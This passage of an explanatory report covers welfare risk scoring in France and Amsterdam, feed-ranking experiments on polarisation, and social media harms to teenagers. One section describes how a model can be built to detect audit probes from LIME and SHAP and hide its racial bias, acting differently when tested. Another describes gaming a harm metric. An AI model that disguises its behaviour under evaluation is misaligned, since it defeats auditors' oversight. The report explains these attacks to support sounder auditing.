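These large disparities appear in the agency's own figures. But the study measures who was selected, not how often the selection was right. CNAF's main reply is that some groups do receive more overpayments. Minutes of an ethics working group, CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), report a long-running overpayment in 31 percent of single parents' files, compared with 18 percent of files overall.

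That justifies some of the disparity. Based on these figures, single parents are about twice as likely as other households to have a long-running overpayment, but they were about five times as likely to face one of the 160,000 score-based checks in 2024. The gap is larger for checks because CNAF ranks households and checks mostly those at the very top of the list, where a group with a moderately higher average risk can fill half the places. The working group expected single parents' share to fall from about 50 percent to between 40 and 43 percent if CNAF checked the top 5 percent of households instead of the top 1 percent.

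If CNAF's only aim is to find as many overpayments as possible with a limited staff, it is right to check the recipients with the highest scores first. But a single parent who has declared everything correctly then probably faces far more checks than a couple who have done the same. This is the same conflict as in Amsterdam, and the French figures don't settle it because they don't include a false positive rate for each group.

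### What the published code added

On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the code of a new model it had begun using that month. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* notes that five days later the agency was still defending the secrecy of its code in court. By the end of January CNAF had not released the previous model, which was in use when the case began.

For each characteristic, the code lists an odds ratio, which multiplies the odds of an overpayment relative to a reference group. Receiving more than €250 a month of the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low-paid workers, has an odds ratio of 2.7 in one part of the model. That would raise a household's probability of an overpayment from 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) to 23 percent (odds of 2.7 to 9). An income of about twice the minimum wage has an odds ratio of 0.5 or less, which lowers the score.

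Anyone can now confirm from the code that the model raises scores for several benefits paid to people on low incomes. It is much harder to tell from the code how the model affects single parents. CNAF excluded almost all variables that directly record a legally protected characteristic, and the variable for a household's work situation puts 98 percent of single parents in the reference group, with an odds ratio of exactly 1. A reader could therefore miss that other variables identify single parents indirectly. For example, part of the model raises the score of households that might receive child maintenance, which mostly means separated parents. The combined effect became clear only from counting the test results, in which single parents made up 40 to 43 percent of the new model's top 5 percent of scores, depending on the period examined.

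Publication also helps readers check how CNAF describes the model. CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) presents the model partly as a way to find households that the agency has underpaid. Checks do find such households, but only as a by-product, because the model targets overpayments.

The same document says, correctly, that fewer than 1 percent of checks rely on the model. But most of the 29.2 million checks in 2025 were automatic comparisons with other agencies' records. CNAF's staff carried out about 1.7 million checks on documents or in person. If the model triggered as many checks in 2025 as in 2024, it accounted for nearly a tenth of these staff checks.

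### The case before the Conseil d'État

The plaintiffs argue that the score breaks the GDPR's rule on automated decisions and discriminates against protected groups. CNAF answers that an inspector always decides whether to open a check, and that 37 percent of households with scores of 0.9 or above went unchecked for a year. The plaintiffs point out that the chance of a check rises steadily with the score, from 28 percent for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63 percent for scores above 0.9. Inspectors work from lists sorted by score, and the ethics working group noted that they check nearly everyone in the top 1 percent. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the question is whether the score plays a decisive part, and these figures favour the plaintiffs' argument that it does.

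On discrimination, CNAF says a model of benefit errors can't avoid using recipients' economic situation, because most benefits depend on income. According to the plaintiffs' filing, the agency accepts that its targeting falls "by construction" more on low-income households than on better-off ones, though less on households with no income at all. It also disputes that its own statisticians' study is reliable evidence. The working group saw random selection, which would mean giving up the model, as the only way to avoid using economic circumstances.

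The Défenseure des droits, France's official rights watchdog, gave the court an opinion in October 2025. La Quadrature du Net (2026) describes it as confirming "serious discrimination". In the passage the plaintiffs quote in their filing, the watchdog found only that CNAF had not shown that the extra checks were necessary or that there was no indirect discrimination. The difference may not matter if the court places the burden of proof on the agency, as CNAF's own working group thought it should.

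Ten more organisations joined the case in November 2025, and La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in spring 2026. No judgment appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### Explanations built to look innocent

No one has shown that Amsterdam or CNAF tried to deceive its auditors, but an institution that wanted to could exploit the way some audits work.

Auditors who can't read a complex model often test it from outside with popular tools such as LIME and SHAP. These tools make many altered copies of a person's record, feed them to the model and check which changes affect the output. If changing the person's race alters the score, the tool lists race as a factor.

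In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to fool both LIME and SHAP. The altered copies tend to look unlike real people, because the tools change facts without checking that they fit together. A copy might describe a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise such copies and built it into a deliberately racist model, which judged real defendants by race alone but switched to an irrelevant fact when the detector identified an altered copy. On the COMPAS data, LIME then almost never ranked race as the most important factor. The attack was less effective against SHAP.

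Volkswagen's diesel cars used the same trick, running cleaner when they detected an emissions test. The remedy there was to measure emissions on the road, and a similar check works for models. A model whose racial bias is hidden from a tool must still treat real people differently by race, so comparing outcomes between groups would expose it. A directly readable model, such as Smart Check's, would also be much harder to disguise. The 2020 attack used research data. It is evidence that these tools can be fooled, not that any institution has fooled an auditor this way.

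### Safety metrics that a platform can game

Outcome measures can also fail if the institution can change the measurement without changing the outcome. Regulators in Britain and the EU increasingly expect platforms to measure how much harmful content their feeds show. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines what happens when a platform knows the metric in advance.

Suppose a regulator uses software to score posts from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) and requires the average score in teenagers' feeds to stay below 0.20. A video that promotes starvation diets scores 0.95. The platform gives the video a blander caption and thumbnail, and the score falls to 0.15. The platform could fill the whole feed with videos altered this way and still meet the requirement.

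Burnat and Davidson's repair is to group all versions of the same content and give each one the highest score that any version receives. The bland version then scores 0.95 as well, so swapping captions gains the platform nothing. They prove that no smaller correction would work if every version must get the same score and no score may go down. They also prove a limit on the harm:

H ≤ M / α + η

H is the harmful share of what users see, and M is the average corrected score. Each harmful group has a highest score, and α is the lowest of these. The last term, η, allows for mistakes in grouping or labelling. If M is 0.20, α is 0.85 and there are no mistakes, at most 23.5 percent of what users see can be harmful.

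In an invented catalogue of ten items, a platform that maximised its own benefit passed an audit under the uncorrected metric while showing only harmful content. Correcting the metric reduced the harmful share to 7.4 percent. Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, the correction reduced the average harmful share from 100 percent to 11.6 percent.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the scoring software misses a kind of harm altogether. If every version of some harmful post scores below 0.05, then α is below 0.05 and the formula allows a harmful share above 400 percent, which rules out nothing. Labels that are accurate on average aren't enough either, because a platform could concentrate on the few harmful posts that the auditors had labelled harmless. Somebody also has to decide which posts count as versions of each other, and Burnat and Davidson leave out the lobbying that decision would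 attract.

The researchers tested the method only on made-up scores and offer no evidence that a platform has gamed a safety metric in this way. When Ofcom, the British regulator, warned about gaming of recommender systems, it meant users who manipulate the ranking. An audit can also mislead by accurately describing a feed that the company has temporarily changed, as critics say happened in Meta's 2020 election studies.

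### What openness changed

In Amsterdam, the city rather than outside auditors found the fault that ended the project, because it had tested for bias, run a trial and followed up the results. The journalists' audit mostly came afterwards, and its main new finding was the effect on parents. Openness still mattered politically, because a city that had kept its results secret would have been under less pressure to stop. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found it very hard to defend a pilot that had shown enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

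In France, disclosure gave the plaintiffs better evidence but did not end the use of the score. The statisticians' count of who was selected helped the plaintiffs more than the code did, which suggests that campaigners and regulators should ask for outcomes by group first. Even complete figures might not end the dispute, because CNAF openly says that its targeting falls more on poorer households, and the two sides disagree about whether that is acceptable.

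Some of Smart Check's critics also objected to things the city had never hidden. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, read the plans and concluded that no technical correction could make it legitimate to judge applicants by other people's past behaviour. That is a moral objection, and disclosure only lets people make it earlier and with better information. He also warned that balancing the model for migrants as a whole could leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing could reduce this problem, though the groups soon become too small to measure.

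Stopping Smart Check didn't make Amsterdam's welfare checks fair. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, and its own earlier test had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, regards the return to the old process as almost a decision not to decide, since that process has its own biases. The city promised a report on bias in its human decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

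## What field experiments show about feeds and attitudes

Experiments that randomly assign people to feeds can test whether the posts they see change their minds, whereas an audit can only show which posts a feed selects. Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55 degrees. In the United States, the average gap grew from about 25 degrees in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, or roughly 0.6 degrees a year.

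### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics design experiments on its users during the 2020 presidential election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. The experiment covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

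Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, and what they saw changed a lot. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly from the control group's. The experiment was big enough to detect an effect on affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations (SD), so it would probably have detected even a small shift.

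Two companion experiments, each with about 23,000 Facebook users, gave similar results. One removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. Princeton SPIA reports that these users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and that their polarisation did not change. They also knew less about current events, because more of the reshared news came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. In the other experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

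Meta could reject a proposed design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published. But Meta controlled the ranked feed that served as the comparison, and it changed that feed during the experiments.

### The emergency changes

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its feed around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues' paper did not report these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset of links, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after election day and stayed low until early March 2021.

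That matters because Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 percent smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Suppose the chronological feed had 100 untrustworthy posts and a ranked feed of the same size had 59. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's number by 24 percent throughout the experiment, there would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22 percent instead of 41. This estimate is rough. The experiment began almost six weeks before the election, so the measures covered only part of it, but a surge of election rumours may also have hidden some of their effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of whole news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts with two or more reports against them.

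The journal *Science* published the criticism with an editorial and a reply from the original authors, according to Courthouse News. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The original paper included a caveat that a different alternative to Facebook's ranking might have produced different results, but this does not address the criticism, which is about the Facebook feed that the alternative replaced.

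The dispute weakens the finding about exposure more than the finding about attitudes. The control group's feed had unusually little misinformation, so the experiment can't show how well Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from it. But if the emergency measures widened the difference between the two groups' feeds, it is more striking that their attitudes stayed the same. A few weeks of extra dubious news apparently had little effect on most people's political views.

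A chronological feed is also a poor substitute for a better algorithm. Haugen had recommended one, but Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election?* concludes from the experiment that chronological feeds may not improve social media. A chronological feed no longer rewards posts for provoking replies, but it also lacks the rules that demote spam and unreliable sources. A null result could therefore mean that a benefit and a harm of similar size offset each other.

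### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most people in the Meta experiments had used a ranked feed for years before the researchers took it away. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested switching people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. They didn't need X's help because X lets users choose between the two. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 percent had used the ranked feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so random assignment produced four groups.

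| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on policy priorities, the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine. On an index of all these questions, they ended up 0.12 standard deviations to the right of people who had stayed on the chronological feed (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who switched was to the right of about 55 percent of those who stayed.

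Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect (0.02 SD). This half of the experiment had three times as many people as the other, so its results can rule out a shift back to the left close to 0.12 SD. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected party identification or affective polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people chose to follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked one contained 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations, 27 percent more from political activists and 20 percent more conservative posts, but only 3 percent more liberal ones. People the researchers switched to the ranked feed then began following conservative activists.

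Maya and Joel are two invented users. Maya has always used the chronological feed. Researchers switch her to the ranked feed, which shows her a conservative activist, and she follows him. Joel has used the ranked feed for years and followed the same activist long ago. When the researchers switch Joel to the chronological feed, he keeps seeing the activist's posts because he still follows him. The switch therefore changes what Maya reads far more than what Joel reads.

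The evidence fits this account fairly well. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people like Maya contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. For people like Joel, the researchers found no significant change. In the table, people who switched to the ranked feed ended up with views on Zelensky similar to those of people who had used it all along. The same mechanism could explain the null result on Facebook, where researchers removed the algorithm but kept users' friends and followed pages.

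But the experiment didn't test this directly, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again. The explanation relies on comparing people who had chosen different feeds. The chronological users were somewhat older, more often white and better educated, and they used X more for serious news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on these traits, but people who choose to turn off an algorithm may differ in other ways, such as a stronger wish to control what they read. The data on followed accounts also came from only 556 of the original chronological users. Opinions may also last simply because people don't forget an argument when their feed changes.

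The size and direction of the effect probably depend on the platform. X's feed tilted to the right in 2023, and an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts before Elon Musk bought the company. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift in views, while Democrats' views barely changed. An algorithm that boosted both sides equally might push people in opposite directions and leave the average view unchanged.

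### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching feeds changes many things at once, including how much news, entertainment and politics people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position of hostile political posts. They had a language model check each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

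In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. The extension changed nothing for three days, then spent seven days moving hostile posts far down the page for one group and inserting extra ones at random positions for another. Each group had its own control group. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they chose not to remove posts because of possible concerns about censorship.

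| | Fewer hostile posts (727 people, with controls) | More hostile posts (529 people, with controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while scrolling, out of 100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness while scrolling, out of 100 | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

Piccardi and colleagues estimated that the change in warmth equalled about three years of the national trend. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that two degrees may look small but is meaningful in research on polarisation. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the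 researchers wanted.

The estimates are imprecise, however, and the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Cutting hostile posts by 91 percent also moved people no more than increasing them by 23 percent, which is odd. Chance could explain this, or the added posts may have had an unusually strong effect because the researchers took them from other participants' feeds and matched them to the reader's politics. The differences in emotion had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody measured whether the differences in warmth lasted more than a day.

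The experiment shows that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents, but it didn't test the effect of engagement-based ranking, because both the treatment and control groups started from X's ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had found that Twitter's ranking selects more hostile posts than a chronological feed does, which suggests that ranking could also affect those feelings. Yet when Gauthier and colleagues tested this directly by switching the ranking on, affective polarisation did not change. Perhaps ranking adds too few hostile posts to affect polarisation, even though removing nearly all of them does.

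Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. This suggests that X could demote hostile posts without losing much business, though the study was too small to rule out modest losses. The study also offered a way to test a platform's features in real-world conditions without the platform's cooperation. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that such tests generally need this cooperation and that researchers rarely get it.

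### Five alternative feeds over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of extension for much longer and on three platforms at once. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people assigned to one of five alternative rankings, and compared these people with a control group. The sample was 9,386 people. Three of the rankings won places in a competition among researchers.

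Two rankings used Google's Perspective software to rank posts higher if they showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and moral outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that broke stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both sides would find valuable. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

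On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap on the feeling thermometer shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt warmer towards the other party and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The ranking that added news (0.044 SD) and the one that lifted constructive posts while pushing down outrage (0.042 SD) each had a significant effect. The other three estimates were also reductions, but were not individually significant.

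Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees to two and a half years of rising polarisation. The effect looks smaller in standard deviations, because 0.027 SD is about one year of the long-term American trend. The two conversions differ partly because the researchers' index also included a question about whether people would be comfortable being friends with someone from the other party. Either way, the effect is small for six months of treatment.

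Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. The rise suggests that X's ranking does not already keep people on the site as long as possible, at least on desktop computers, and that X could make its feed less divisive without losing users' attention.

The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence. They made people's reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. Most of this decline came from adding news and from challenging stereotypes, so one of the two rankings that reduced polarisation also made the feed less pleasant. People may have disliked reading bad news, or missed the posts it displaced.

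The main result is less secure than the sample size suggests. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and the effect on polarisation was significant only at the 5 percent level. Fewer than half of the participants completed the final survey, although dropout rates were similar across groups. Google's Jigsaw unit, which makes Perspective, partly funded the two rankings that used it. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones, so changing the whole service could have a larger effect.

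### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People and length | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram; 3 months, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | None detected | Meta changed its ranking during the study |
| Reshares, as told by Princeton SPIA | 23,000 on Facebook; 3 months, 2020 | No reshared posts | None on polarisation; news knowledge fell | Same as above |
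| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook; 3 months, 2020 | A third fewer like-minded posts | None on eight measures | Most like-minded posts remained |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 1,206 on X; 7 weeks, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | 0.12 SD to the right; none on polarisation | Participants had earlier chosen the chronological feed |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 3,759 on X; 7 weeks, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | None detected | Participants kept the accounts they followed |
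| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X; 7 days, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or up | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder | Last survey one day after the end |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X; 6 months, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | Polarisation down 0.027 SD | Desktop only; many skipped the last survey |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the platforms. Political posts made up 14 percent of what the Meta control group saw on Facebook and 5 percent on Instagram, but about half of the posts in Gauthier and colleagues' recordings from X. The two teams classified posts differently, but a gap this wide suggests that reordering political posts changes far more of what people read on X than on Facebook or Instagram.

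Results also depend on which attitudes an experiment measures. Most adults settled on a party years ago, but they are still forming opinions about a new criminal case or a war. This may be why X's algorithm shifted views on current events without changing party loyalty. The experiment with hostile posts did change feelings about the other party, but that took a more targeted change than switching feeds.

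The effect of longer exposure is harder to interpret, because small effects could in theory add up. If a feed raised polarisation by 0.03 SD every six weeks, close to the smallest effect the Meta experiments could detect, the total would pass 1 SD in about four years, roughly the whole American increase since 1978. But the change the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found after six months was smaller than this steady build-up would produce, and on the feeling thermometer it was no larger than the change Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. Stray and colleagues think users finish adjusting to a new ranking in about three months. The American trend also began long before social media, and between 1996 and 2012 polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

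None of these experiments changed a whole network so, like Kalra's in India, they do not capture any effect of ranking on what people choose to post. Milli and colleagues point out this limit in the Meta experiment. A feed can also alter the network itself. Solomon Messing noted in a letter to *Science* that recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarise the relationships people form on a platform, which reordering posts would not change.

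Stray and colleagues expect that changing the ranking for everyone would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, because creators would start to write for the new ranking. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to fake compassion, as X's users learned to fish for replies. If everyone had a chronological feed, anyone who wanted attention would have to post constantly to stay at the top.

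A platform could measure these effects by assigning whole communities with few links between them to different feeds. Outsiders can't do that on Facebook or X. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) suggests using open networks such as Bluesky, where researchers can build their own feeds, apps and moderation tools for real users. This avoids the need for permission and the risk that a company secretly changes the comparison feed. But researchers would still control only part of the system, and results from Bluesky might not apply to a much larger platform with different users.

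### The case that exposure is rare

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) make the best-known sceptical argument in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. They say public debate exaggerates how much false and extremist content people see, how far algorithms are responsible, and how much this content changes society.

Their first complaint is that exposure figures are reported without a total for comparison. Newspapers widely reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but these posts were about 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their feeds. In surveys, Americans guess that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Fake news sites made up about 0.1 percent of the average American's media diet, measured against all news and television.

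Budak and colleagues argue that demand matters more than algorithms, citing studies that found little sign of a YouTube rabbit hole. They add that when the far-right network Parler went offline in 2021, its users' total consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because they went elsewhere. They also point to experiments in which people were paid to leave Facebook. In the United States, leaving reduced disagreement on issues but had no measurable effect on affective polarisation. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left had less positive views of other groups afterwards, perhaps because they lost contact with those groups.

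The later experiments leave the first of these claims mostly intact, since none of them found that the average user sees much false or extremist content. But they show that looking for harm only in such content was too narrow. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, hostile partisan posts made up 10.6 percent of what participants saw before the experiment began. The figure for X as a whole would be lower, because the researchers had screened out users who saw little politics, but such posts are still far from rare. Moving these posts in the feed changed how participants felt about their political opponents. A post can be hostile without being false or extremist, so a count of fake news sites would miss most of them.

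The claim about algorithms needs more revision. Budak and colleagues wrote that nobody had established large algorithmic effects on people's information diets or attitudes, relying heavily on the Meta result. Gauthier and colleagues have since shown that an algorithm can greatly change a person's news diet, shift some opinions and influence whom the person follows. The demand that Budak and colleagues contrast with algorithms may therefore come partly from earlier recommendations. Their broader point, that experiments have not shown feeds to be a main cause of national polarisation, still stands. The two camps also overlap, since Budak and Guess both co-authored the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

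Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect exposure to be higher elsewhere, because platforms spend less on moderation there and their software handles many languages badly. In 2020, Facebook devoted only 13 percent of its work hours on misleading content to countries outside the United States.

### How a small average can hide a large effect

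Budak and colleagues report that exposure is concentrated among a small share of users. Around the 2016 election, 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious websites. On YouTube in late 2020, 6.3 percent of users accounted for about 80 percent of exposures to extremist channels.

The Twitter figure means that if 10,000 users saw 10,000 dubious links in total, the 100 most exposed users would see 80 each. The other 9,900 would see only 2,000 between them, so most users would see none, even though the average is one.

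Average effects can mislead in the same way. If a share s of users changes by an amount e and nobody else changes at all, the average effect is

average effect = s × e

The average change in polarisation doesn't show how the change was distributed. An average fall of 1.5 degrees could mean that everyone moved by 1.5 degrees, which would hardly matter to any individual. It could also mean that 5 percent of people moved by 30 degrees and the rest didn't move, which would greatly change how some people see their neighbours.

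A harm concentrated in a few users can also go undetected. If a feed worsens hostility by 0.5 SD, a large effect, but only in the heaviest 1 percent of users, the average effect is 0.005 SD. An experiment on a random sample would need about 1.25 million people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, far more than any of the experiments in the table. An experiment on those heavy users alone would need about 125 people.

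Researchers would have to identify those 125 people from records of what they had already seen, and platforms hold most of those records. Budak and colleagues therefore want platforms to report exposure among the heaviest consumers as well as the average user, and to help outside researchers run experiments on the heaviest consumers. Kalra's experiment in India shows the value of this, because the heaviest viewers of toxic posts drove its main result.

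These experiments are also limited to people who agreed to take part and, in several cases, to let researchers record their feeds. Someone who spends hours a day on extremist channels and distrusts universities is unlikely to volunteer, so even a very large sample may include few of the people a feed could harm most.

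## What is known about harm to young users

The experiments on political attitudes recruited adults, but most lawsuits over feeds concern children and teenagers. These lawsuits often fail to separate the claims that feeds show minors harmful material, that design features make them use an app compulsively, and that either of these damages their mental health. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a feed can show a 14-year-old harmful material without making her ill, and she can spend hours compulsively watching videos that are individually harmless.

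### What feeds show to teenagers

Researchers usually test exposure to harmful content with accounts that pose as teenagers. Fatmaelzahraa Eltaher and colleagues (2025) ran accounts with stated ages of 13 and 18 on three video platforms. In tests that involved only scrolling, they judged 15 percent of YouTube's recommendations to the 13-year-old accounts harmful, compared with 8 percent for the 18-year-old ones, whereas a working age filter would show less harmful content to younger users.

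The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, reported much higher figures in 2025. It used accounts posing as a 15-year-old girl, which had already engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. The charity judged that 97 percent of the videos Instagram then recommended were harmful, as were 96 percent of TikTok's. Meta criticised the method as limited. The result is alarming for depressed teenagers, but it is weak evidence about the average feed because the accounts had already shown a strong interest in such posts.

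An unpublished Meta study, which Reuters obtained and reported in October 2025, gives a better idea of real feeds. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then examined what they had seen over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5 percent of the posts they saw were "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3 percent among the rest. Meta's researchers warned that they couldn't tell whether the posts caused the feelings or unhappy teenagers sought out the posts. The company said the research showed its commitment to understanding young people's experiences.

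In 2021 Instagram also surveyed about 238,000 users on what they had encountered in the previous week. Among those aged 13 to 15, 19 percent said they had seen unwanted nudity, 13 percent had received unwanted sexual advances, and 8 percent had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader, told the Senate about the survey in 2023, and court filings later revealed more of it. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer, and nobody checked the answers against the posts.

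Meta says that such surveys measure something different from its published figures, which estimate the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts. They do, but even a tiny share of views can reach many people. If 1 view in 2,000 was of a post showing self-harm and a teenager saw 200 posts a day, she would have about an even chance of seeing at least one such post each week.

Meta has added many protections for teenagers since then. In September 2025 Béjar and academic researchers published tests of 47 Instagram safety tools. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available and that 8 worked fully. Meta called the report misleading. There is strong evidence that feeds show harmful material to some minors, but estimates of how much depend heavily on who decides what counts as harmful.

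### Whether design drives compulsive use

Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much people use their phones against their own wishes. They offered about 2,000 American adults payments to cut their use and tools to limit it, and estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of social media use. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of a platform's design from the ordinary appeal of gossip and jokes.

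Kalra's experiment in India better isolates the effect of ranking. Users given random feeds spent 35 percent less time on the platform. They may simply have found random posts less interesting, so the drop shows that personalisation increases use, but not that it makes people use the platform against their will.

TikTok tested a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after a set time, and it cut their average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. These internal figures became public in October 2024, when public radio journalists read text that had been faultily redacted in Kentucky's lawsuit against the company. TikTok said the lawsuit took outdated documents out of context. The test shows that a prompt is a weak way to reduce use, but teenagers who were content with the time they spent on the app would also have dismissed it.

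How many people have a problem depends on the definition. Facebook surveyed 20,000 American users in 2018 and reported that 3.1 percent had serious problems with sleep, work or relationships and felt unable to control their use. According to a plaintiffs' filing made public in November 2025, another 55 percent had milder problems, which Facebook left out of its report. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) found a similar gap among 380 adult Instagram users. Of these, 18 percent thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2 percent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction.

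Both surveys covered adults, but Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed 4,285 American children from about age 10 to 14. Nearly a third reported increasingly addictive use of social media, with signs such as failed attempts to cut down. These children were about twice as likely as those with low addictive use to report suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Total screen time at age 10 did not predict suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Compulsive use may therefore matter more than time spent, though unhappiness might well lead to both compulsive use and suicidal thoughts.

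### What happens when people stop

The best test of the claim about mental health is to have a random group stop using a platform. Meta and outside academics, who also ran the 2020 feed experiments together, did this with about 20,000 Facebook users and 16,000 Instagram users. Allcott and colleagues (2025) report that, compared with stopping for one week, stopping for six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 SD for Facebook users and 0.04 SD for Instagram users. The largest Instagram effect, about 0.11 SD, was among women aged 18 to 24, the group closest to the teenage girls in the lawsuits.

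Results from smaller trials are mixed. Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues (2025) pooled 32 of them and found an average improvement in wellbeing of 0.17 standard deviations. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten trials of complete abstinence and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. Participants know whether they have given up an app, so some may report feeling better because they expected to.

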